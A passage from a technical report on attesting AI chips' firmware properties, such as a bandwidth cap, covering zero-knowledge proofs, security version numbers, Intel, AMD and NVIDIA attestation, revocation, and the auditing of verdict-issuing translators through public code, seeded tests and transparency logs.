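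If the regulator and operator had listed build 1 before its flaw was discovered, its chips would have produced valid proofs too. Somebody still has to examine the firmware, as a certifier would. Imamura objects for this reason that the protocol removes the trusted party "only at the protocol layer".

Chen and colleagues partly concede the point, claiming only that no single, global authority is necessary. This would help two rival states with competent laboratories much more than a small regulator, which might have nobody to ask except the vendor.

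Both sides also still depend on whoever vouches for the modules. A ring signature is useful only if the regulator knows that the key behind the commitment belongs to a genuine chip, and for today's AI chips the manufacturer provides that assurance.

The 2006 protocol has the opposite weakness. Its certifier can be a recognized expert, but as Imamura points out, the certificate proves only that the certifier signed, not that any inspection took place. The protocol has one privacy advantage, which is that the certifier doesn't have to show the regulator the list of approved configurations. Sadeghi and Stüble wanted the list to stay secret because a verifier that can read it could refuse any property whose list includes a product it dislikes.

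### Newer proofs for existing hardware

Since 2008, cryptographers have developed shorter proofs that a secret is on a list. *ZKAttest* (Faz-Hernández, Ladd and Maram, 2021) uses one by Jens Groth and Markulf Kohlweiss, which grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. It shows that one of several Pedersen commitments is a commitment to zero. This would fit the 2008 protocol well, because each y_j is a commitment to the difference between the chip's configuration and an entry on the list, which is zero for the right entry. Chen and colleagues had listed finding a proof that grows more slowly than the list as an open problem.

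*ZKAttest* addresses a different problem, the privacy of people who log in to websites with security keys. These devices sign with ECDSA, a standard signature scheme, and their attestations reveal which batch or device the user has. *ZKAttest* lets the user prove that a valid ECDSA signature exists under some key on a public list, and it requires no hardware changes. Faz-Hernández and colleagues have implemented the scheme and published the code.

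This technique hides which key signed, not which configuration the chip is running, but a certifier could combine it with sealing to hide both. If builds 2, 3 and 4 each had an ordinary ECDSA key that the chip could use only while running that build, the host could prove that one of the three keys had signed the nonce without revealing which. The result would resemble the group signatures of 2004, except that no manager could identify the signer.

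Such proofs are easy to get wrong. Faz-Hernández and colleagues built on an earlier published protocol and found that its verification step did not use one of the commitments, so the protocol did not prove what it was supposed to. The reused β in the 2006 revocation proof is a similar mistake. A regulator would want independent cryptographers to examine the design and the code.

### Quantum computers

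A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms and break RSA. An operator who had one could open a Pedersen commitment as any configuration, so neither protocol would prevent cheating. Old reports from the 2008 protocol would still hide the configuration, because the hiding does not depend on any computation being hard. Reports that include the 2006 revocation proof could reveal it, because the host sends F = f^r in that proof. A quantum computer could recover r from F, remove h^r from C, and test the remaining value against each known build.

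Work on quantum-resistant replacements has focused on hiding which device signed, rather than which configuration it has. *Collaborative, Segregated NIZK (CoSNIZK) and More Efficient Lattice-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation*, by Chen, Hough and El Kassem, describes a scheme in which the TPM and its host build a proof together while the TPM's key stays hidden from the host. The scheme's signatures are 38 kilobytes, compared with about 2 megabytes in earlier work. It divides the work similarly to the 2006 and 2008 protocols, between a small trusted module and a more powerful host that nobody else trusts.

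Revocation has been much more expensive. Jeudy and Sanders (2026), in *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*, review schemes in which a device proves that it did not create any of the signatures on a revocation list:

| Earlier quantum-resistant scheme | Signature size | Time to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-based, 2019 | about 200 MB | not reported |
| Lattice-based, 2019 | about 850 MB | hundreds of seconds |
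| Hash-based, 2024, with 1,000 entries on the list | about 11.8 MB | close to 90 seconds |

Jeudy and Sanders presented their own design at Eurocrypt 2026. Its signatures are smaller than those of the 2024 scheme. The part that needs a zero-knowledge proof stays the same size however long the list is, although the device still sends one short value per entry. They also say that proofs of unequal discrete logarithms do not seem to carry over to lattices, the mathematical structures behind their scheme. The 2006 revocation proof uses that technique, so it would have to be replaced rather than just given larger numbers.

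For a short list of firmware builds, a vendor could instead use the simple command that Chen and colleagues set aside in 2008. The module would compare its configuration with the list and sign the answer with a standardized quantum-resistant signature scheme, adding a few kilobytes to each report.

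## Keeping certificates current after updates and flaws

A translator's verdict and a cryptographic proof both rely on the certifier's last judgment of the firmware, which may be out of date. In the running example, 100 chips keep passing after a researcher finds a way to lift the cap on build 1. Chip makers have long faced a similar problem in getting remote parties to stop trusting machines that lack a security patch. Their main tool is the security version number (SVN).

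### How a security version number works

The vendor puts the security version number (SVN) inside the signed firmware image, so an operator can't change it without breaking the signature. The chip stores the lowest SVN it will accept in fuses or other protected storage. Raising this minimum after a security fix prevents the chip from going back to the flawed builds.

Intel's processors make a weaker version of this check when they load microcode. Scott_R_Intel, a moderator of the company's forum, writes in the post *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that the processor compares the new microcode's SVN with the current one and refuses a lower value. But microcode reloads every time the computer starts, so an operator could in principle restart with an older BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer) and get older microcode. The attestation report would then show the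 lower SVN, so a verifier could detect the change.

Because many builds share an SVN, a verifier can require an SVN of at least N without knowing the exact build. In SGX, Intel's protected environment for individual programs, each machine has 17 SVNs. Intel publishes a list of levels for each type of processor, with the newest first. The verifier goes down the list and stops at the first level where each of the machine's SVNs is at least as high as the corresponding one in the level, so a new version of one component can't make up for an old version of another.

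Intel's sample list has two levels that differ only in the last number:

| Last SVN on the machine | Level it reaches | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | first | UpToDate |
| 5 to 10 | second | OutOfDate |
| 4 or less | none | not supported |

### One TCB recovery at Intel

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of parts that must work correctly for security to hold. When Intel finds a flaw in it, the company starts a TCB recovery, which adds patched components and lets verifiers identify machines that lack them. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives the dates for recovery number 19:

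1. **Disclosure.** On May 13, 2025, Intel disclosed several flaws, including one called Indirect Target Selection that affected Ice Lake server processors.
2. **Patch.** Ice Lake operators could load new microcode through the operating system, but had to shut down all SGX programs before raising the SVN. Some newer Xeon 6 servers needed a new BIOS and a full restart.
3. **New reference data.** Intel published a new list of levels the same day, but only verifiers that asked for the "early" edition received it.
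4. **New labels.** Those verifiers could now label unpatched machines as out of date.
5. **Grace period.** For 12 months, verifiers that used the default edition kept judging machines by an older list.
6. **Rejection.** On May 13, 2026, the new list became the default. Intel only supplies the labels, so each relying party still decided whether to reject a machine.

Step 4 went wrong for some operators. Intel admitted that its early list required a BIOS update for certain machines even though microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. The error dated from mid-May, and Intel planned to correct it on August 8. In the meantime, correctly patched machines could not get the best label.

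Intel's *Platform TCB* defines six labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | fully patched, and no known advisory applies |
| SWHardeningNeeded | patched, but the protected software also needs changes |
| ConfigurationNeeded | patched, but a hardware setting leaves a weakness |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | patched, but both problems apply |
| OutOfDate | patches are missing |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | patches are missing and a hardware setting needs attention |

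Some labels remain even when the operator is diligent. For certain flaws, a machine gets "ConfigurationNeeded" whenever hyper-threading (running two tasks on one processor core) is on. Intel also says its reference data can't show whether a protected program contains the necessary software changes, so "SWHardeningNeeded" can remain after the developer has made them.

A relying party can set its own grace period. One of Intel's sample policies accepts an out-of-date machine for seven months, counted from the date of the machine's current level rather than from the disclosure of the flaw. If that level is dated May 13 and Intel discloses a new flaw on August 12, the policy would accept the machine until December 13, only four months after the disclosure.

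### How long the grace period lasts

Intel's default grace period has grown. Beekman (2025) writes in *Act now* that the valid editions of Intel's list used to be at most six weeks apart, but that the gap grew to six months for the March 2024 recovery and 12 months for the November 2024 recovery. Verifiers that relied only on Intel's signature could not tell the editions apart, so an operator could postpone patches for a year without the customer noticing. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells attestation software and had reported the problem to Intel. In April 2025, Intel began publishing signed edition numbers that verifiers can check.

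A year is long enough for several recoveries to overlap. On May 1, 2026, the default list still reflected recovery 18, from November 2024, although Intel had since begun recoveries 19, 20 and 21. A machine could therefore lack the patches from three recoveries and still get the label "UpToDate". Recovery 21 began on February 10, 2026 and becomes the default on February 10, 2027.

Intel justifies waiting on the grounds that immediate enforcement could deny service to a large share of a relying party's users. Patches do take time to arrive. In *SGX.Fail*, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues examined BIOS updates from six computer and motherboard makers for earlier SGX flaws. The typical maker took 52 days after disclosure to cover half of its affected products. HP was the fastest at 25 days, and Lenovo the slowest at 125.

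Intel disclosed two groups of flaws on August 9, 2022, but affected machines still passed as trusted two months later. The researchers used one of these machines to join the Secret network, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy, and extracted a master key that could decrypt its private data. Intel had planned to finish the recovery by March 7, 2023, but after hearing from the researchers, it moved the date up to November 29, 2022, for some machines.

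Sometimes Intel releases a patch before verifiers can check for it. In an August 11, 2026 advisory about some Xeon 6 processors, Intel (2026) released new microcode but said the TCB recovery was only planned.

### AMD's version-dependent keys

AMD's server processors derive their signing key from a secret seed and the firmware version. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* lists four components whose version numbers go into the key: the security processor's bootloader, its operating system, the firmware that protects virtual machines, and the microcode. An update that raises any of these numbers gives the chip a new key. AMD's certificate for that key covers one chip at one combination of versions, according to the IETF wiki.

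According to enclaive, a chip can compute the keys for its current firmware version and all lower ones, but not for higher ones. A chain of hashes can enforce this. Suppose the key for version 3 is the seed hashed seven times, the key for version 2 is the seed hashed eight times, and the key for version 1 is the seed hashed nine times. Version 2 firmware can hash its key once more to get the key for version 1, but it can't reverse a hash to get the key for version 3. If version 2 has a flaw that lets an attacker steal its key, the attacker therefore still can't pose as a patched machine. The protection fails if the seed leaks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the seed from one generation of AMD's processors.

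Like AMD, Intel issues separate certificates for each level of a machine. The main practical difference is that AMD has no equivalent of Intel's six labels. Instead, each verifier sets its own minimum for each of the four numbers, and an open-source library documented on pkg.go.dev has a function that compares the numbers one by one.

In AMD's design, installing new firmware does not block the old version until the operator issues a separate "commit" command, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. A regulator should therefore check the chip's stored minimum as well as its current SVN. Otherwise, a chip on build 2 with a stored minimum of 1 could obtain a verdict and then go back to build 1.

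The Linux kernel documentation also describes a command that sets the version shown in attestation reports. An operator could set every machine's reported version to the lowest one the verifier accepts, which would hide which machines have newer firmware. AMD's reports give the installed version in another field, so they still reveal this, but a report designed for a regulator could omit that field.

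### NVIDIA GPUs and Caliptra

NVIDIA's attestation relies on exact measurements and has no comparable "at least N" test. In the draft token by Kostal and colleagues, SVNs, a TCB date and a list of advisories appear only in the Intel part. NVIDIA's open-source driver reads a version number from the GPU's fuses when it prepares some of the firmware, which suggests that the hardware blocks older versions. But the verifier doesn't receive this number in the token.

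The GPU part has fields that a property certificate would need. For each certificate that supports the GPU's key or the manifests, the verifier can state when the certificate expires, whether the issuer has revoked it, and why.

Caliptra, the open-source component for measuring and attesting firmware, comes closer to what a regulator would want. Its startup code compares the security version number (SVN) of its own firmware with a minimum stored in fuses, and refuses to run the firmware if its SVN is lower. The fuses have room for 128 increases, enough for 32 years if the vendor raised the minimum every three months. Caliptra's certificates contain both the firmware's SVN and the minimum in the fuses, so a verifier can see whether the chip could still load firmware with a lower SVN. A chip maker would have to extend the same protection to the firmware that enforces a bandwidth cap.

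### What a minimum SVN would miss

Suppose the regulator in the running example responds to the flaw in build 1 by requiring an SVN of at least 2. This rejects the 100 chips on build 1 and passes the other 900, which is the right result for the current fleet. But a chip on build 5, which has no cap, would also pass because its SVN is 3.

The test also gets the fleet right only because build 2 happens to have a higher SVN than build 1. If the flaw were in build 2 instead, no minimum would work, because builds 2 and 3 share an SVN:

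| Test | Flaw in build 1 | Flaw in build 2 instead |
|---|---|---|
| SVN of at least 2 | rejects only the 100 flawed chips | passes the 300 flawed chips and rejects 100 sound ones |
| SVN of at least 3 | rejects the 100 flawed chips and 700 sound ones | rejects the 300 flawed chips and 500 sound ones |
| A certificate for each build | rejects only the 100 flawed chips | rejects only the 300 flawed chips |

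The vendor decides when to raise the SVN, and it does so for what it regards as security flaws, usually ones that let an attacker steal a customer's data or run unauthorized code. A customer who lifts the bandwidth cap on their own chips has not attacked anyone in this sense, so the vendor might fix the problem as an ordinary bug and leave the SVN unchanged. It might also offer customers the rule doesn't cover an uncapped build with every security patch and the highest SVN.

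### A second counter for governance functions

The vendor could add a separate governance number that it raises only when an update fixes a flaw in the cap. Build 1 would have a governance number of 1, builds 2 to 4 would have 2, and build 5 would have 0. A chip with a stored minimum of 2 would reject both build 1 and build 5, even without a network connection.

A separate signing key for capped builds would keep out build 5 but not build 1, because build 1 is also a capped build. The counter would keep out both builds. It would also fit existing formats, since Intel already tracks separate SVNs for different components, and several of the 16 component entries in its sample list are unused. Nobody is known to have proposed such a counter for AI chips.

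The counter would have drawbacks:

- The vendor would still assign the numbers, so the certifier would have to check the number in each build before signing a certificate.
- If the minimum is in fuses, nobody can undo a mistaken increase. A chip could be left with no acceptable firmware until the vendor released a new build.
- One counter could not serve several rules well. If a flaw in a location check raised the number, chips with a working bandwidth cap would fail too. Separate counters would avoid this, but each extra number in a report would help the regulator work out the exact build.

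A counter would therefore work best as protection against rollback, alongside certificates for individual builds.

### Expiry dates and revocation lists

A certifier can withdraw a certificate by letting it expire or by putting it on a revocation list. Expiry needs no message to the translator, but it is slow. If certificates last 90 days and flaws appear at random times, a wrong certificate stays valid for 45 days on average. With 30-day certificates, the average falls to 15 days, but the certifier has to sign about 49 certificates a year for the four builds. If the certifier then went offline for a month, the whole fleet would fail, including chips with sound firmware.

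A revocation list can take effect within hours if the translator receives it. An operator that hosts the translator could block the new list and keep supplying the old one. The list therefore needs its own expiry date, after which the translator refuses to give any verdict. Intel says its reference data work this way and commonly expire after 30 days. But an expiry date doesn't help if the issuer keeps signing fresh copies of an outdated list, as Intel does during its grace periods.

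An online revocation service like NVIDIA's avoids having to distribute a list. The draft by Kostal and colleagues includes a claim that shows whether the service's answer contained the verifier's nonce, so an operator can't reuse an old "not revoked" answer. With the 2006 cryptographic protocol, each chip would have to prove that its hidden configuration is not on the list.

A regulator could reasonably combine certificates that last several months with a revocation list that expires every few days.

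The vendor's support policy can also end a certificate's useful life. Once a processor's servicing lifetime ends, Intel stops assessing it for flaws, and from the next TCB recovery the processor no longer gets a positive result under Intel's newest list. Before that, Intel may offer extended servicing for a fee. If a regulator copied this rule, an old AI chip could fail even if nobody had found a flaw in its cap. The certifier would need access to the firmware and enough funding to keep examining chips that the vendor no longer supports.

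### Who may declare a flaw

Intel decides when a TCB recovery starts and when it becomes the default. The 2022 delay shows why a regulator might not want to leave these decisions to the vendor, which has to consider its customers' inconvenience and its own reputation. The certifier should be able to withdraw its own certificate without the vendor's consent.

Outsiders also need a way to report flaws, since independent researchers may find them first. But if a rival state could suspend build 3 just by alleging a flaw, it could make 400 chips fail attestation overnight. One solution would be to require whoever reports a flaw to demonstrate it on a real chip, and to let a single certifier suspend the certificate for up to 14 days while others try to reproduce the result. Permanent revocation would need as many signatures as the original certificate.

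The certifier would also have to decide when to publish a revocation. Revoking build 1 would reveal to every operator that its cap has a weakness, and some of them may look for it. Vendors usually prepare a patch before they disclose a security flaw, and the certifier could likewise wait for a patch before revoking. But an operator that already knew about the flaw could keep exploiting it until the patch was ready.

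### Workloads during the grace period

In confidential computing, a grace period mainly puts the customer's data at risk, but with a bandwidth cap, the operator asking for more time may also want to exploit the flaw. Without its cap, a chip in the example could exchange data at up to 1,028 GB/s, about five times the limit. A 12-month grace period would let the operator of the 100 flawed chips use that speed throughout.

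An operator may also disagree about how serious a flaw is. *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) describes Flashbots' response to new flaws in TDX, Intel's protection for virtual machines. Flashbots, which builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, had already patched the systems it considered affected. It saw less urgency for another system because no untrusted users there had special privileges. A regulator could not accept that argument from an AI operator, because the operator is the privileged user the regulator distrusts.

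Immediate rejection would also have drawbacks. Updating a chip's firmware usually requires restarting it, which interrupts any training run that uses it. The run can continue from its last saved state, but the operator may have to update many chips together. If the operator could restart 50 chips a day, moving the 100 chips to build 3 would take two days. A deadline of one or two weeks would leave time for testing and problems, and still be much shorter than Intel's 12 months.

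During that time, the translator could replace the ordinary verdict with "certificate under notice until June 15". The regulator could let work continue if the operator keeps the affected chips in small, separate groups or provides network traffic logs. After the deadline, these chips would fail attestation. The notice would reveal how many chips run the flawed build, but rejecting them would reveal this too.

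Jobs that are already running need new verdicts. Kostal and colleagues note that an attestation result describes the device only at the moment it supplied its evidence, so a token issued the day before a flaw is disclosed remains formally valid until it expires. The regulator should make the operator attest again whenever the certifier revokes a build. Reassessing verdicts from before the disclosure is a separate problem.

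### More flaws and shorter-lived certificates

AI tools are making flaws easier to find, which shortens the time a certificate stays correct. Suppose researchers find a way around the cap in any given build once every two years on average. If that rate is constant, a new certificate has a 61% chance of surviving its first year. If the rate doubles, the chance falls to 37%, and half of all certificates fail within about 8 months instead of 17.

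The increase may be smaller for AI chip firmware, which is harder to obtain and analyze than most software. Intel began five TCB recoveries between early 2024 and February 2026, about one every six months, so the pace had not yet noticeably sped up. Certifiers can use the same AI tools before they sign, which should make new certificates more reliable.

Flaws may be found faster than they can be fixed. If the vendor had no patch ready, the certifier would have to either revoke the certificate for a build that has no replacement or leave in force a certificate it knows to be wrong.

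Frequent patches also create a conflict between security and certification. If the vendor released a security fix every four weeks and the certifier took three weeks to examine each build, then for three weeks out of every four the operator would have to run either a certified build with a known flaw or a patched build without a certificate. Automated audits could shorten the wait. In Imamura's design, even a one-line patch needs a new audit, but a machine can repeat the audit without a human reviewer.

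The certifier could also issue a provisional certificate on the day of release if a source code comparison showed no change to the limiter or its dependencies. This certificate should expire when the full review is due, perhaps after 30 days, because a patch elsewhere can still affect the cap. For example, a new background task could delay the limiter's checks and let through more than 0.2 GB in a millisecond.

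## Auditing the translator

Even a correct, current certificate gives no protection if the translator ignores it. The regulator sees only the translator's verdict and cannot tell a false one from a true one. Sadeghi and Stüble call a component in this position "fully trusted", meaning that it could violate the security requirements of both the device's owner and the party requesting attestation.

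### How a translator can fail

| Failure | What an auditor could see | What would stay invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mapping: a chip on build 5 passes | a test report from build 5 that passes | which real chips benefited |
| Outdated mapping: build 1 still passes after its certificate is withdrawn | an old date on the certificate list, if the verdict states it | the error itself, if the verdict has no date |
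| Different answers to different parties | two conflicting verdicts on one chip, if the parties compare them | everything, to a party that sees only its own verdicts |
| A special build approved for one customer | an unexplained certificate, if there is a public record of certificates | everything, if there is no such record |
| A stolen signing key | verdicts missing from the translator's own records | the forgery, to anyone who checks only the signature |
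| Pressure from a government | any of the signs above | the order, which may be secret |

An auditor who could read every chip's measurements would catch most of these failures, but would also learn which build each chip runs. The remedies differ in how much of that information they reveal.

### Code that outsiders can run

If the translator's source code is public, anyone with a chip's report can run the code and compare the result with the official verdict. Customers can already do something similar for ordinary attestation with NVIDIA's local verifier, which is available through software kits for C++, Rust and Python.

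If the cloud service passed a report that the local verifier rejected, a customer would know that the two were applying different rules. Agreement between them proves less because both normally get their reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA, so a false manifest would cause errors in both.

Who runs the code also matters. An operator could check the verdicts on its own chips and would complain about wrong rejections, but would have little reason to report a wrong pass. A regulator that ran the code would see the measurements. A neutral auditor could instead check a random sample. If the translator wrongly passed the 100 chips on build 1, a sample of 20 from the fleet of 1,000 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. The auditor would learn the builds of only those 20 chips.

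Public code can still contain mistakes. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points to well-known vulnerabilities in open-source software and concludes that transparency does not ensure security, although it is much better than naive trust. Publishing the code also doesn't prove that the official service runs it.

### Translators that attest themselves

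A translator can prove which code it runs through ordinary attestation:

1. The translator starts inside a TEE and creates its signing key there.
2. The hardware signs a report containing the translator's measurement and its public key.
3. The regulator compiles the published source code and works out what the measurement should be.
4. If the two measurements match, the regulator accepts verdicts signed with that key.

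The exact measurement gives nothing away here, because the translator's code is public and says nothing about the chips' firmware.

NVIDIA says that its attestation service is "deployed in a secure, attested enclave in the cloud", but its introduction to the service gives no measurement for the enclave and no procedure for requesting the enclave's own report. A customer who relies on that introduction has to trust NVIDIA's claim. Imamura's attestable auditor has to be open to inspection because users would otherwise just shift their trust to whoever supplies its reference measurement.

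The measurement covers the translator's program but may not cover data the program loads later, so a genuine translator could still use an outdated certificate list. Each verdict should include the list's version number. This number would be the same for every chip, so it would not reveal the chip's build.

A flaw in the TEE would also cast doubt on verdicts the translator had already signed. In Imamura's design, when the maker revokes a TEE version, certificates issued on it become invalid, and somebody has to rerun the computation on a patched machine. A translator would similarly have to request new reports from the chips and judge them again.

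### Comparing two translators

The regulator could also send each chip's report to two translators and accept the chip only if both pass it. If each wrongly passed 2% of bad reports and their errors were independent, both would pass only 0.04% of bad reports, or one in 2,500. However, using two translators would also reject more good chips. If each wrongly rejected 1% of good reports, about 18 of the 900 good chips would fail at least one check, compared with 9 under a single translator.

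Both translators have to judge the same report. If each used its own nonce, an operator could restart the chip with different firmware between requests. The regulator should choose one nonce for both, and each verdict should include a hash of the complete signed report. The regulator could then compare the hashes to confirm that the reports match, but could not use them to identify the firmware build, because it cannot predict the chip's signature.

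Independence is hard to achieve. Two translators that share a certificate list or a software library will share its errors, and two companies in the same country may receive the same government order. Using a second translator also exposes the fleet's measurements to a second party.

Some cloud services have begun to add a second source of trust. InfoQ (2026) reports that the certificate company DigiCert provides independent attestation alongside Google's own verification. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes a similar precaution at the hardware level for Apple's private AI service on Google Cloud. Any component that could leak users' data if compromised must base its software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker who stole one vendor's key would still need the other's.

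### Seeded tests

An auditor can test a translator by sending it reports that should fail and seeing whether any pass. Most of these reports need genuine signatures, because the translator would reject a forged one before it checked any certificates. The auditor therefore needs real chips, some running build 1 after its certificate is withdrawn and others running build 5.

Suppose the translator wrongly passes 2% of bad reports. A single test then misses the problem with a probability of 0.98, and n independent tests all miss it with a probability of 0.98^n. For a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor needs:

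0.98^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

So 149 tests are enough. Rarer errors need many more:

| Share of bad reports that wrongly pass | Tests needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The tests have to be independent, so the auditor can't just send the same report 149 times, because software usually handles identical cases the same way. A translator that doesn't check expiry dates will pass every report that relies on an expired certificate, though it may reject all other bad reports. The auditor should vary the build, the settings, the age of the certificate and the nonce, ideally in the proportions that real violations would have.

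The calculation fails if the translator can recognize tests. Suppose it rejects every bad report from the auditor's chips but passes build 1 on the chips of one favored operator. The auditor would then see no errors, however many tests it ran. The translator could recognize the auditor by its chips' identifiers, its network address, or the unusual number of bad reports it sends. If the translator recognizes only 90% of the tests, the error rate that the auditor can observe falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the number of tests needed rises from 149 to 1,497.

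The auditor can make tests harder to recognize by buying chips through ordinary dealers and sending mostly good reports. It could also have an operator load build 1 onto randomly chosen chips in a working fleet, though a dishonest operator could warn the translator. A better defense is to combine the tests with public, attested code, because a reviewer can then check whether the program treats some chips differently.

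### How a log exposes a secret certificate

A public log of every certificate can reveal a special build that only one customer has, which tests are unlikely to find. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (2023), by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues at Microsoft, proposes such a log for cloud software. The paper considers a provider that a local authority forces to spy on one user. The provider sends that user's requests to a malicious version of the service, perhaps presented as a security update, which has a valid signature and passes attestation. The user notices nothing, because the responses don't change.

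The proposed remedy is a code transparency service, which keeps an append-only log of signed statements and returns a receipt for each one. The user's software rejects any program without a receipt. The provider must therefore either give up the attack or record the malicious version where auditors can find it.

The same approach would work for property certificates. Suppose a government orders the vendor and the certifier in the running example to approve a secret build 7, which has no cap, for one operator. The translator accepts only certificates with receipts, so the certifier has to log this one too:

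| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | the log's own rules |
| 2 | version 1 of the bandwidth-cap profile |
| 3 to 6 | certificates for builds 1 to 4 |
| 7 | withdrawal of the certificate for build 1 |
| 8 | certificate for build 7 |

The log combines its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains, which it signs. The receipt for entry 8 contains the signed root and three other hashes: the hash of entry 7, the combined hash of entries 5 and 6, and the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. The translator hashes the certificate, combines the result with these three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root. A log with a million entries would need only 20 hashes per receipt.

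If the log's operator later deleted or changed entry 8, the root would change, and anyone who had kept the old root could prove that the log had been altered. An auditor who reads the log will find a certificate for a build that the vendor never announced, but build 7 can still pass until then. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues rely on deterrence, because the signed certificate is evidence against whoever issued it.

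The vendor could announce build 7 as a routine update, and the auditor would then have to examine the firmware. For this situation, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest that the log could refuse a statement until the provider deposits the relevant files with someone outside the provider's control.

### Logs that hold only hashes

A public list of certificates would disclose the vendor's unreleased builds. The log can avoid this by storing only a hash of each certificate. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes SCITT, an IETF standard for such logs. SCITT allows for this by letting an issuer sign a statement about a hash instead of the full content.

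An auditor who looks at this version of the log sees only eight hashes, because the log does not publish the certificates themselves. The certifier then has to open every entry by giving the auditor the original document. It can explain the first seven. For entry 8, it must either reveal the secret certificate for build 7 or refuse, and a refusal would itself warn the auditor. It cannot pass off a harmless document as entry 8, because the hash would not match.

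Each certificate should include a long random number, so that nobody can identify the certificate by hashing likely contents. The translator also shouldn't attach the receipt to its verdict, because the entry number could reveal the build. It can attach just the signed root, which is the same for all chips.

Outsiders can still count the log's entries and see when they appeared. Birkholz and colleagues warn that combining a log with data from related services could also reveal the order in which a company built and signed its products. None of this shows which chips run which build.

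### Cheating logs, stolen keys and old certificates

A dishonest log operator could show the translator all eight entries and the auditor a version without the secret certificate. The SCITT standard calls this equivocation. If verdicts include the signed root, the regulator can compare it with the root the auditor received. Two different signed roots for the same log length prove that the operator cheated. If the lengths differ, the operator should be able to prove that the longer version only adds entries to the shorter one. The certifier can also register each certificate in several independent logs, so that every operator would have to cheat to hide it.

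A log of certificates would expose a thief who stole the certifier's key, because the certifier would find entries it had not made, but it would not expose a thief who stole the translator's key and signed verdicts directly. To catch the second thief, the translator would have to log a hash of every verdict, and the regulator would have to refuse verdicts without a receipt from the log. The prototype by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues registered 1,550 statements per second, so it could log a verdict for each of the 1,000 chips in under a second.

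Receipts can also help with outdated mappings. A log can issue a new receipt showing that a certificate is still the latest statement in its series at the time of issue. If the translator needs a receipt from the past day, it cannot keep using build 1's certificate for more than a day after the log records the withdrawal.

A log doesn't show that a certificate is true. The certificate for build 1 was in the log from the start, but its cap had a flaw.

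### Logs in use today

Microsoft now runs a service called Signing Transparency, which is based on this work. Microsoft describes it as generally available, but customers can use it to verify only four of Microsoft's own services. One of these is Azure Attestation, which checks attestation reports and issues signed results, so the log already covers something close to a translator. The log records which software Microsoft has signed for Azure Attestation, not the individual results. Microsoft says that someone with a stolen key could still create valid signatures but could not hide them from the log.

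The SCITT standard appeared in June 2026. Its companion document, *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), defines the commands programs would use to communicate with such a log, but it was still a draft in May.

Apple has the best-known log for AI servers. *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) explains that a user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements match a software release in this public log. Apple promised to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or when a relevant update becomes available, whichever is sooner. A special build could therefore run for up to 90 days before researchers could examine it, although they could see its log entry from the start.

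Apple also tries to prevent attacks on individual users. The component that assigns requests to servers has no information about who sent them, so it can't route one person's requests to a compromised machine. A translator usually needs to identify the chip to check the chip's signature, so it could more easily single out one operator.

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders can check that the log is consistent, download each release, and run it on a Mac. They can also read the source code that checks the servers' attestations. Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who runs unattested code on the system.

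Apple added an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved when it announced the extension to Google Cloud in June 2026. It said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer, with an updated security guide later in the year. Apple publishes exact measurements in its log because it wants outsiders to know what its servers run. A chip regulator could copy the structure but would need the version that holds only hashes. No AI chip vendor is known to keep a log of property certificates.

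### Who audits the auditors

Each of these remedies depends on another party that could also fail. For example, Microsoft hired the security firm IOActive to examine its log, so a customer who relies on this review has to trust IOActive. IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) found, among other things, that a public interface disclosed some of the system's internal configuration.

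Apple commissioned an independent examination of how it prepares its servers, including how their measurements are checked against the log. The auditor, EY (2026), concluded that Apple's controls worked, but did not examine the three outside companies that provide physical security at some of the data centers. Apple reviews other auditors' reports on those companies.

Adding more auditors would only lengthen this chain. In practice, the chain ends with things that people accept without another audit or can check for themselves.

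If the translator's code is public, a state that distrusts every auditor but has the experts can read and compile it itself. The log's code can be public too, and Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues record updates to their log's software in the log itself. Their prototype has about 3,500 lines of code, not counting the user tools or the larger framework it runs on.

The regulator still has to know that the public code is running, and it relies on keys inside processors to verify this. Physical attacks published in 2025 extracted attestation keys from current processors. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from listed processors in known data centers, which would at least prevent an attacker from using a key taken from a processor bought elsewhere. If the translator serves rival states, its machines would also need guards or seals that both sides accept.

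Parties with opposed interests can partly replace a trusted auditor. An operator will complain if the translator wrongly rejects its chips, and a rival state will look for chips that the translator wrongly passes. The framework behind Microsoft's log lets members vote on important decisions, such as changes to its security rules. If two rivals were members and each had a veto, neither could quietly change what the log accepts. These checks fail if the parties share an interest in hiding something, as a vendor and its home government might.

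Beyond that, the regulator has to rely on the law. A log can prove that the certifier approved something in entry 8, but only the law can make the certifier open the entry or hold it liable for a false certificate. Birkholz and colleagues leave such liability outside their standard. Domestic law won't help if the government that ordered the secret certificate also controls the courts. Other states would need to agree on a rule in advance, for example to stop accepting a translator's verdicts if its certifier leaves a log entry unexplained for 30 days.

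## Sealing exact measurements for later disputes

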